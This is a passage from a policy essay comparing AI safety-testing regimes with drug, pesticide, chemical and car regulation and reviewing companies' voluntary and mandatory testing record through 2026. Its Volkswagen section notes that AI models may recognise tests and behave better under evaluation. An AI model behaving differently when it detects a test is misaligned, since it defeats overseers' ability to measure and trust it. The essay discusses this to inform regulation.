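| Car | Certify that it meets safety standards | Nothing, under those standards | A developer's own tests, backed by a power to withdraw the model |

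### Doctors may prescribe what makers may not promote

A drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective for its intended uses. According to FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a drug is safe for a particular use when the benefits of that use outweigh the potential risks. A drug that makes patients very ill may therefore be safe for treating cancer but not for treating headaches.

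After the FDA approves a drug for one purpose, doctors may generally prescribe it for another if they judge that it suits the patient. This is called off-label prescribing, and it includes giving an approved drug at a different dose. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* explains that the FDA traditionally hasn't regulated the practice of medicine, and that more than half of drug use in cancer care is off-label. Doctors often have good reasons to prescribe off-label, for example when a child needs a drug that the company tested only in adults.

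The legal limit applies to the drug's maker. A company whose drug is approved only for epilepsy may not advertise it for back pain, but a doctor may prescribe it for back pain and the patient may take it.

To enforce that limit, officials have to establish what the maker intended. When the FDA revised its definition of intended use, it rejected a commenter's argument that only a company's promotional claims should count as evidence. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2021), a product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can also show intent. But the FDA won't conclude that a company intends an unapproved use solely because the company knows that doctors prescribe the drug that way. Europe's conditional ban on image editors without safeguards is stricter, because it covers misuse that a company could foresee, even if the company didn't intend it.

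### How much prescribing goes beyond the tests

Off-label prescribing is common, and most of it has little evidence behind it. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* used nationally representative US data from 2001 to match 160 common drugs with the diagnoses doctors prescribed them for. About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that, or about 15% of all use, had little or no scientific support. For gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, 83% of use was off-label.

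In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), Eguale's team studied 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec, whose electronic records included the reason for each prescription. Of 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009, 11.8% were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence, according to The Rheumatologist.

The Quebec team also found 12.5 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months on approved uses and 19.7 on off-label ones. After adjustment for other differences between patients and drugs, the off-label rate was 44% higher. The excess came mostly from uses without strong evidence, where the adjusted rate was 54% higher than for approved uses. For off-label uses with strong evidence it was 10% higher, which could be due to chance. The team only observed patients, so doctors may have turned to untested uses for people who were already harder to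 treat. Still, patients seem to have been safer when strong evidence supported the use, whether or not Canada's drug regulator had approved it.

This system doesn't require anyone to study a new use of an approved drug, even when that use becomes common. Regulators approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, estimate that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label.

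### What happened when a maker promoted the wrong use

The limit on promotion has been hard to enforce. Warner-Lambert promoted gabapentin for back pain, depression, migraine and other conditions, although the FDA had approved it only for some kinds of epilepsy and, from 2002, for nerve pain after shingles. The company pleaded guilty in 2004 and paid $430 million. It had been selling the drug for ten years, and the penalty was less than two months' revenue from it at the 2004 rate of $2.72 billion a year.

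Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues (2011), in *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use*, studied 58,817 first prescriptions for gabapentin among elderly people in two state programs. They compared prescribing trends before and after the whistleblower's sealed complaint in August 1996, its publication in January 2000 and the settlement in May 2004. Off-label use grew faster once the company knew about the investigation, kept growing at about the same pace once the public knew, and fell only after the settlement. By the time of the settlement, about five patients were starting the drug for nerve pain or psychiatric disorders for each one who started it for epilepsy.

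This was one drug in two states, and something else that happened in 2004 may explain part of the fall. A study of several such settlements, described in an abstract posted by Public Citizen, found that on average they led to a significant drop in off-label use. The findings are compatible, because a settlement can change what doctors do even though, in the gabapentin case, the eight years of investigation before it did not. A regulator who relies on settlements to enforce AI rules should expect a similar delay, during which developers might release several generations of models.

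Limits on promotion also raise First Amendment problems. Krause's *Truth, Falsity, and Fraud* recounts *United States v. Caronia*, a 2012 case in which a federal appeals court held that the government couldn't use the drug law's misbranding rules to forbid a salesman's truthful statements about off-label uses. A law that told AI developers which uses they could advertise would probably face the same objection.

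Drug law is therefore a partial precedent for AI. The United States requires expensive tests before a drug goes on sale and enforces that requirement against the maker, while leaving doctors free to try the drug for other uses. That freedom has drawbacks, but the government can enforce the testing requirement without restricting doctors.

But patients can't get most of these drugs without a licensed doctor, who knows something about both the drug and the patient and can lose the license. Chatbot users usually have no such person to consult. The nearest equivalent is an access limit, which is weaker because Calder would check who was asking but might never learn what they did with the answer.

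### Pesticides: a label that binds the user

Pesticide law takes the opposite approach. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review a pesticide's label and register the product before anyone may sell it. EPA's *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA)* explains that registration assures the product won't cause unreasonable environmental harm "if used in accordance with specifications". Using it in any other way is unlawful, a rule commonly summarized as "The label is the law" (EPA, *Pesticide Labeling Consistency*). NPIC's *Regulation of Pesticide Labels* notes that every registered label carries a warning to that effect.

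Pesticide law turns the conditions of a safety test into conditions of use. Suppose a company tests a weedkiller at one liter per hectare and finds that it doesn't harm fish in nearby streams. The label then sets one liter per hectare as the maximum. A farmer who sprays four liters breaks federal law, and the company's results don't show that fish are safe at that rate.

Pesticide law is the clearest case of what people fear from AI testing, a safety test that leads to restrictions on everyone who buys the product. The EPA can refuse to register an untested pesticide without regulating how farmers use it, just as the FDA can refuse to approve a drug without supervising doctors. Legislators chose to also require users to follow the label because a pesticide that has been tested can still pollute a stream if a farmer misuses it.

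That duty is also much harder to enforce than registration. An official can check at a desk whether a product is registered, but has to go to the field to learn how much of it a farmer sprayed, so many small breaches probably go unseen. States have the main responsibility for enforcing the duty. *Use Inspections & Follow-up Enforcement*, a guide for inspectors, notes that the section creating the offense does not give federal inspectors the right to enter the farm.

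A similar AI law would make it an offense to break a developer's terms of use. This would be a bad idea unless officials also reviewed the terms, as the EPA reviews pesticide labels. Otherwise, Calder could protect its own business by forbidding customers in its terms to train a competing model on its answers, and any customer who did so would be committing a crime.

A label for a language model would also be hard to write. A weedkiller label can give a dose, a crop and a distance from water, but a language model has no dose, and nobody can list in advance the conversations in which it has proved safe. Its label would more likely list forbidden topics, which would be use prohibitions with little connection to the conditions of any test.

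### Chemicals: notice before a new use

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA leaves known uses of some industrial chemicals alone but designates certain new ones as *significant new uses*. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it manufactures, imports or processes a chemical for such a use. EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA* explains that the agency can use this time to evaluate the plan, and may prohibit or limit it. The new use can't begin until the EPA has made a decision on the notice, even if the 90 days have passed, according to EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances* (2023).

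This restricts use conditionally, and it applies only to companies that make or process chemicals. It also brings back testing when a company plans a new use. The EPA encourages companies to talk to it before filing, so that they have time to run any tests that would help it judge the risk. A drug maker has no comparable duty when doctors find a new use for its product.

This rule's weakness is that officials have to think of a use before the rule can cover it. If the EPA hasn't designated a use as significant, a company can start it without giving notice under the rule.

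SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act already have something like a new-use rule in their provisions on substantially modified models. Those provisions depend on what the developer does to the model, which is easier to see than what customers do with it. Suppose Calder tested its model as a chatbot and now wants to connect it to laboratory robots. A new-use rule could require Calder to give notice and test how well the model can run an experiment by itself. The rule wouldn't affect customers who only wanted help with letters.

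On the earlier figures, however, a ninety-day delay to a new model would cost Calder so much that even the European fines would not reliably deter it from releasing early. A new feature would usually be worth less than a new model, but the rule would still need either a shorter waiting period or a heavier penalty. It would also have to require notice only for a short list of changes, because a developer that had to give notice of every small update would always be waiting.

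### Cars: standards for the product, whatever the journey

American car safety law hardly mentions uses. Federal standards set minimum performance for parts such as seat belts and door latches, and the maker certifies that its cars meet them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has run its own compliance tests since 1968, but it doesn't approve cars or issue certificates. A maker that discovers a safety defect, or a failure to meet a standard, must tell the agency, notify owners and provide a remedy. If the maker won't act, the agency can order a recall.

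A seat belt has to hold whether or not the driver's trip is legal, and nobody has to list the trips for which a car is suitable. Police enforce speed limits and licensing rules for drivers, but NHTSA can establish that a door latch fails without showing that any driver broke those rules.

The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that the fatality rate has fallen by 80% over six decades, and credits new designs, automation and federal standards. That is an impressive record for a system without prior approval, though it doesn't show that self-certification works better than approval would have. Recalls depend on owners bringing their cars in, and the Congressional Research Service lists recall completion rates among the problems Congress may want to address.

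Carmakers have some freedom in how they check that a car complies. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the test procedures in the standards apply to the agency's own testing, and that a maker may certify a car even if the car's design doesn't allow those tests. An AI law could likewise let developers choose their own methods and have the government use its own tests to check compliance.

Of the four, car law is the closest to Europe's AI Act. Under both, companies release products without waiting for permission, and officials can step in later. A recall can even work better for AI, because a developer can change a model on its own servers, while car owners have to take their cars to a garage. Anthropic, for example, put a new filter on Claude Fable 5 without customers having to bring anything in. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers can't recall them.

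### Volkswagen's cars behaved well only in the laboratory

A product standard is only as good as its test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests for years while exceeding the limits on the road. Emissions fall under a different law from seat belts, and that law requires the maker to obtain a certificate from the EPA before selling the car, so this was a failure of official clearance, not of self-certification.

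Volkswagen engineers installed software that detected emissions tests. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, which together closely matched the official test procedure. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, were affected, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software was reportedly in 11 million cars worldwide.

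Official checks after sale also missed Volkswagen's defeat devices. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that carmakers had to retest cars already on the road and that the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither check revealed a problem. Regulators in Europe, who relied more on government testing before sale, didn't find one either.

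Outsiders found Volkswagen's cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted much more in real driving. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 on the road. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the emission limits, while the BMW met them, which showed that a diesel could comply in real driving. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered to fix it with a voluntary recall. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

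In the United States, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025) reports that the company has paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation in total, or about €3,000 for each affected car. A German court sentenced two managers to prison in May 2025 and gave two others suspended sentences. The criminal cases continue, and in November 2026 Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal* reported a new attempt at a fraud trial.

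All of these penalties fell on the company or its managers, and nobody had to prohibit driving the cars. But the size of the penalties surprised carmakers, which had faced much smaller ones before. The EPA had been catching manufacturers with similar devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973, and in 1998 Honda settled for $267 million and Ford for $7.8 million. The threat of a €33 billion bill might have deterred Volkswagen's managers, but in 2009 they had no reason to expect one that large.

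The Volkswagen case matters for AI because recent models often respond as if their input might be a test. After the case, the EPA added checks for software that detects tests and warned carmakers that it might require extra tests. An AI regulator could likewise keep some tests secret, vary them, and examine how a model behaves with real customers. It could also let outsiders examine that behavior, since the West Virginia team succeeded by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

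The comparison with Volkswagen isn't exact. People there decided to cheat, and a prosecutor could look for their messages and code. An AI model may behave differently under test even though nobody at the developer wanted it to, so threatening staff with prison wouldn't necessarily prevent it. A law patterned on the Clean Air Act's ban on defeat devices could still be useful. It could forbid developers to train a model to recognize safety tests and behave better in them, which would restrict developers without prohibiting any use.

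### No single purpose, no fixed product, no agreed limit

Several advocates of clearance for AI start from these older systems. Mark and Scher propose three as models, all of which regulate products that do one job. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design first and its production separately. Drug regulators follow a product from early research until after it goes on sale. Nuclear regulators require permits to build and to run a reactor, and they also require features that prevent accidents.

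A general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Suppose Calder listed 1,000 intended purposes and a government team needed a month to test each one. Four teams would need almost 21 years, and customers would have thought of new purposes long before the teams finished. If Calder instead wrote "general assistance" on the label, no use would be off-label, so limits on promoting off-label uses would have no effect.

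AI testers therefore mostly work from a list of harms, not a list of purposes, so a good result means something different than it does for a drug. When the FDA calls a drug safe, it has weighed the benefits and risks of one use. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also includes a test of whether benefits outweigh risks, but it covers the whole model at once, so a verifier would have to weigh benefits such as help with millions of cover letters against a small chance of a pandemic.

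The older approach suits AI products with a single job. By May 2024 the FDA had authorized more than 800 medical devices that use AI (Salvador 2024, *Certified Safe*). A program that looks for tumors in X-rays has an intended purpose, and testers can measure how often it is right. The approach is harder to apply to a general model that somebody might use to build such a program.

Drugs and cars also stay much the same after approval, whereas a developer can change a model every week. Volkswagen's repairs suggest how slowly officials may review software changes. The EPA and California's regulator approved the repairs in batches between January 2017 and July 2018, and rejected one, for Passats with manual gearboxes. Mark and Scher themselves warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Exempting small updates would help, but a small update can weaken a safeguard, and it is hard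 to know which ones do without testing.

The lack of an agreed standard may be the most serious gap, because without one a regulator can't say what counts as a failure. Salvador wants governments to consider clearance seriously, but lists groundwork they should do before applying it to frontier models. The researchers in West Virginia could compare their readings with a published limit for nitrogen oxides, which the cars had clearly exceeded. A university team that found Calder's model helping novices to grow a virus would have no such limit, and could compare the result only with whatever Calder had promised in its own framework.

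## How voluntary testing has worked

Without an agreed limit, people have mostly judged AI developers by their own promises. Developers have made public promises about testing since 2023, and several research groups have checked how well they kept those promises.

### The promises to the White House

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", partly by independent experts. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024.

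The July version of the promise covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. Calder could have trained a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 and released it untested without breaking the promise. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

The White House set up no way to check whether companies complied. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked afterwards in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to attack its models, and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the others with the rest of the team.

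The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically passed four questions about labeling audio and image content. Without those points, the average would be about 50%.

The answers to particular questions are more informative than the totals.

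| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports what people shouldn't use its models for | 15 |
| It shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its red-teaming covers every kind of risk in the commitments | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |

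Every company described what its models could do, which also helps promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks, and only they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The researchers found that even OpenAI hadn't adequately reported its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses.

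These scores measure what companies could show, which may differ from what they did. A company that tested its models thoroughly but said nothing about it would get no credit, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. But Wang and colleagues marked generously. They credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

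### The promises in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds.

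This promise is easier to check because it has a deadline and requires a document. Shortly after the French summit, The Midas Project (2025), which tracks companies' safety promises, reported that most of the original sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) had counted the same number in May. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai are missing from METR's list. The last three are the only Chinese signatories, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three had published a framework.

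The hardest promise for a company to make is to hold back a model. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for doing this, so fewer than half of the twenty signatories had published such conditions ten months after the deadline. Only seven of the frameworks covered how to bring out a model's full abilities in a test. This omission is serious because a company that doesn't try hard to make its model do something dangerous will probably see no danger in the results.

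### Grades for the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. The paper rated the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Nuclear power has had decades to develop its safety practices, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural for an industry as young as AI. But they also calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best practice from its competitors on every criterion would score 54%. The median company could therefore triple its score just by making promises that its competitors had already made.

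Much of the weakness is in the wording. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. This wording, like Calder's promise to "weigh" a bad test result, leaves a company free to release the model anyway.

Several companies also measured risk against what their competitors had released. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that makes the world more dangerous than it already is. If a rival releases a model that helps novices grow a virus, the company can release an equally dangerous model and keep its promise, because the second model adds little risk. The next company can then cite both models to justify releasing its own. Every framework in the industry could become weaker in this way, even if its wording stayed the same.

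Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written frameworks, and a company with a vague framework may still test carefully. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to having outsiders check their compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, before the summer's break-ins.

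| Company | Risk assessment, including testing | Safety framework | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D |
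| Mistral | F | F | F | Not graded |

The previous edition had already found that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower overall grade in the later one and only Meta got a higher grade. The institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the changes in grades.

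The most worrying finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. They argue that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one overtake it. But if its rivals set the same condition, a company's promise to pause gives the public little protection.

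The reviewers also criticized limited testing. They found that xAI had published no data on whether its models could do AI research, and that its procedures didn't tie release decisions to whether a model had crossed a threshold. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight models, whose users can build the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That is a fair point about filters, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul, which the institute was still asking for in July 2026.

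Axios also cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A less concerned panel might have given some Cs instead of Ds, but it would still have found that four leading developers had retreated from their promises to pause.

### Government tests by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first American testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

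The agreements allow testing before and after release, and officials can do some of it in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may take part, and a task force called TRAINS gives regular feedback.

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if it did them all after the first agreements. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements", which is plausible because outside testers do find faults, as the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks showed. But when NIST announced the total, it didn't disclose how long the testers had, what they found, or what the developers changed.

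In the summer of 2026 the government interrupted two releases, although neither interruption is known to have begun with a CAISI test. Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners on June 26. The broad launch came 13 days later, on July 9, after the government had worked closely with OpenAI, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Google said later in July that it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

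CAISI can't stop a release under these agreements. If it found that Calder's model could break into hospital computer systems, it could tell Calder but couldn't require a fix. But officials from other agencies may take part in the test, and one of their departments might have legal power to act, as Commerce did in June. A company that volunteers for a test can therefore receive a binding order. That makes the test more useful to the public, but it also gives Calder a reason not to volunteer its most worrying model.

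The tester's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. There is no public evidence that this has changed a test result. But the White House negotiates with these companies and may have reasons to want a particular model released or held back, so it would be better if the testers didn't answer to it.

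### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The framework President Trump ordered in June was supposed to give this testing a regular procedure. The White House finished it on time in August but didn't publish it, so most of what the public knows comes from people who attended meetings about it.

The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The review lasts up to 30 days, though officials had earlier considered 90 (Mondaq, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*).

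Sources told Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. These precautions seem to be the most useful part of the framework, since OpenAI's prototype caused damage while it was still inside the company.

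Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes the test more accurate, because developers often add abilities and safeguards late, but it leaves little time for repairs. If Calder submits its finished model 30 days before launch and the testers find a serious flaw on day 25, it must fix the flaw within five days or postpone the launch.

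The framework excludes open-weight models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. Testing an open-weight model before release is more valuable than testing a closed one, because nobody can recall it afterward. Officials may have excluded these models for a commercial reason, fearing that testing would discourage American companies from publishing them when Chinese ones are so popular.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some details secret. The threshold for which models are covered is classified, and a published list of hacking tests could help developers prepare or show foreign governments what American officials worry about. But the June order doesn't classify the framework. When Axios asked about this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Chris McGuire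 of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling".

Secrecy also leaves developers unequally informed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, and Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended a meeting about it on August 4. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A developer that wasn't invited can't find out whether its next model is covered, or plan for a month of review.

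Because the terms are secret, outsiders also can't count how many companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues could study the earlier commitments, made in 2023, because they could read them and turn them into 30 questions.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, Trump published the next set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later reports. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments but are not on the list.

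The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. It sets out four layers of protection: technical controls, a team inside the company that monitors them, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

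The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on December 3, after its AI task force met with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
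| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Anyone should be able to check whether a company has announced its plan, and missing a date that the White House has published would be embarrassing. But a company can meet all five deadlines without testing any models. Calder could hire an auditor on December 31, ask it to review one department's paperwork, and be on time. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The company sets its own "minimum internal standards", so Calder would again be choosing its pass mark. The board committee only has to have "aimed" to meet in January, so a company would still comply if its committee tried to meet then but couldn't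 find a date.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments state precisely what the goal is and what evidence would show that a company has met it, and that the public be able to verify that companies keep them. They suggested, for example, a public report six months after a company signs. The accord is now precise about when companies must act but much less precise about what they must achieve. It would help a great deal if each auditor published a short statement of what it examined, what access it had and what it found.

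### Why developers tested

It is much harder to know why developers kept the promises they did. An outsider would see the same test whether Calder ran it because it had promised to, because it feared a new law, or because banks won't buy a model that leaks their customers' data.

Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months between signing and scoring, so the researchers doubt that the extra two months explain the difference. They think the first group's ordinary business practices probably fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies would have done some of what they promised anyway.

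The timing of some companies' decisions suggests that government pressure mattered. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to its models while the government was blocking two of them. A few months later, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, which has to rely on developers' goodwill, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

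But models also became much more dangerous during the same months. A developer alarmed by its own model would have wanted more testing at about the time governments began to ask for it. Separating the two causes would require comparing developers that had similar models but faced different legal threats, and there are too few frontier developers for that.

Mistral got the lowest score of the nine companies in the index, even though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law of any of the governments discussed here. This is some evidence that the threat of law is not enough. One explanation is that the European Commission couldn't yet fine developers of general-purpose models when the reviewers collected their evidence. Its powers to do so began two months later, on August 2, 2026.

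The four leading developers weakened their promises to pause even though laws were approaching. Publishing a framework or accepting a month of tests is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than giving up a finished model. Any pressure they felt seems to have led to more documents and testing without making them keep the promise that would have been hardest to keep.

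## How mandatory testing has worked

A law should be harder for a developer to get out of than a promise, which it can soften when keeping it becomes expensive. Several governments have now required some form of AI testing for long enough to see whether companies obeyed. Judging each law requires knowing what companies have to test, who checks, how many complied and what happened to the rest, but governments have published surprisingly little of this information.

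### New York City's audits of hiring software

The law with the best compliance data is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, not frontier models. The city has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

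The auditor compares how often the tool favors people of different sexes and races. Suppose it advances 40 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an *impact ratio* of 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

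In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits, much as a job seeker would. The students found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants.

The compliance rate could be higher than 18 out of 391, or less than 5%, because nobody can tell from the employers' websites how many of them had to publish anything. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters look at the score and then read the résumé can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. If only 18 of the employers used covered tools, all of them may have complied, but if 200 did, 91% of those 200 broke the law.

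Employers also have a reason to read the rules narrowly. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to any rejected applicant who wants to sue. An employer that publishes nothing risks a fine only if the city notices. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so a year with an unaudited tool could cost more than $500,000.

The city detected few possible violations in the first two years, according to the New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints, and it received two. When state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while the auditors found at least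 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

A better helpline probably wouldn't have produced many more complaints, because rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them. An employer that ignores the law also doesn't give applicants the notice that would have told them.

Local Law 144 requires employers that use hiring tools to have them audited. Thousands of employers use these tools out of public view, while the few companies that build them advertise them openly. If the city had required the sellers to have each tool audited instead, it would have had far fewer companies to check, though a general audit of a tool gives less information about how it treats one employer's applicants.

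### China's filing system

China has tested far more AI services before release than any other country. Its interim measures on generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice this covers almost every public chatbot. A company can't lawfully open its service until the regulator accepts the filing, so the measures work as a clearance law even though the procedure's Chinese name means "filing."

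The standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specialized services. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31. A national standard with largely the same approach replaced this one in November 2025.

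| Test | Minimum question bank | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions covering the 31 risks | 2,000, from which the company samples at least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company can test its own service or hire an outside assessor, and officials run their own checks before they accept the filing. These pass marks are much more definite than anything in California's or Europe's law, so a company knows before it files whether it has met them, at least on its own test questions.

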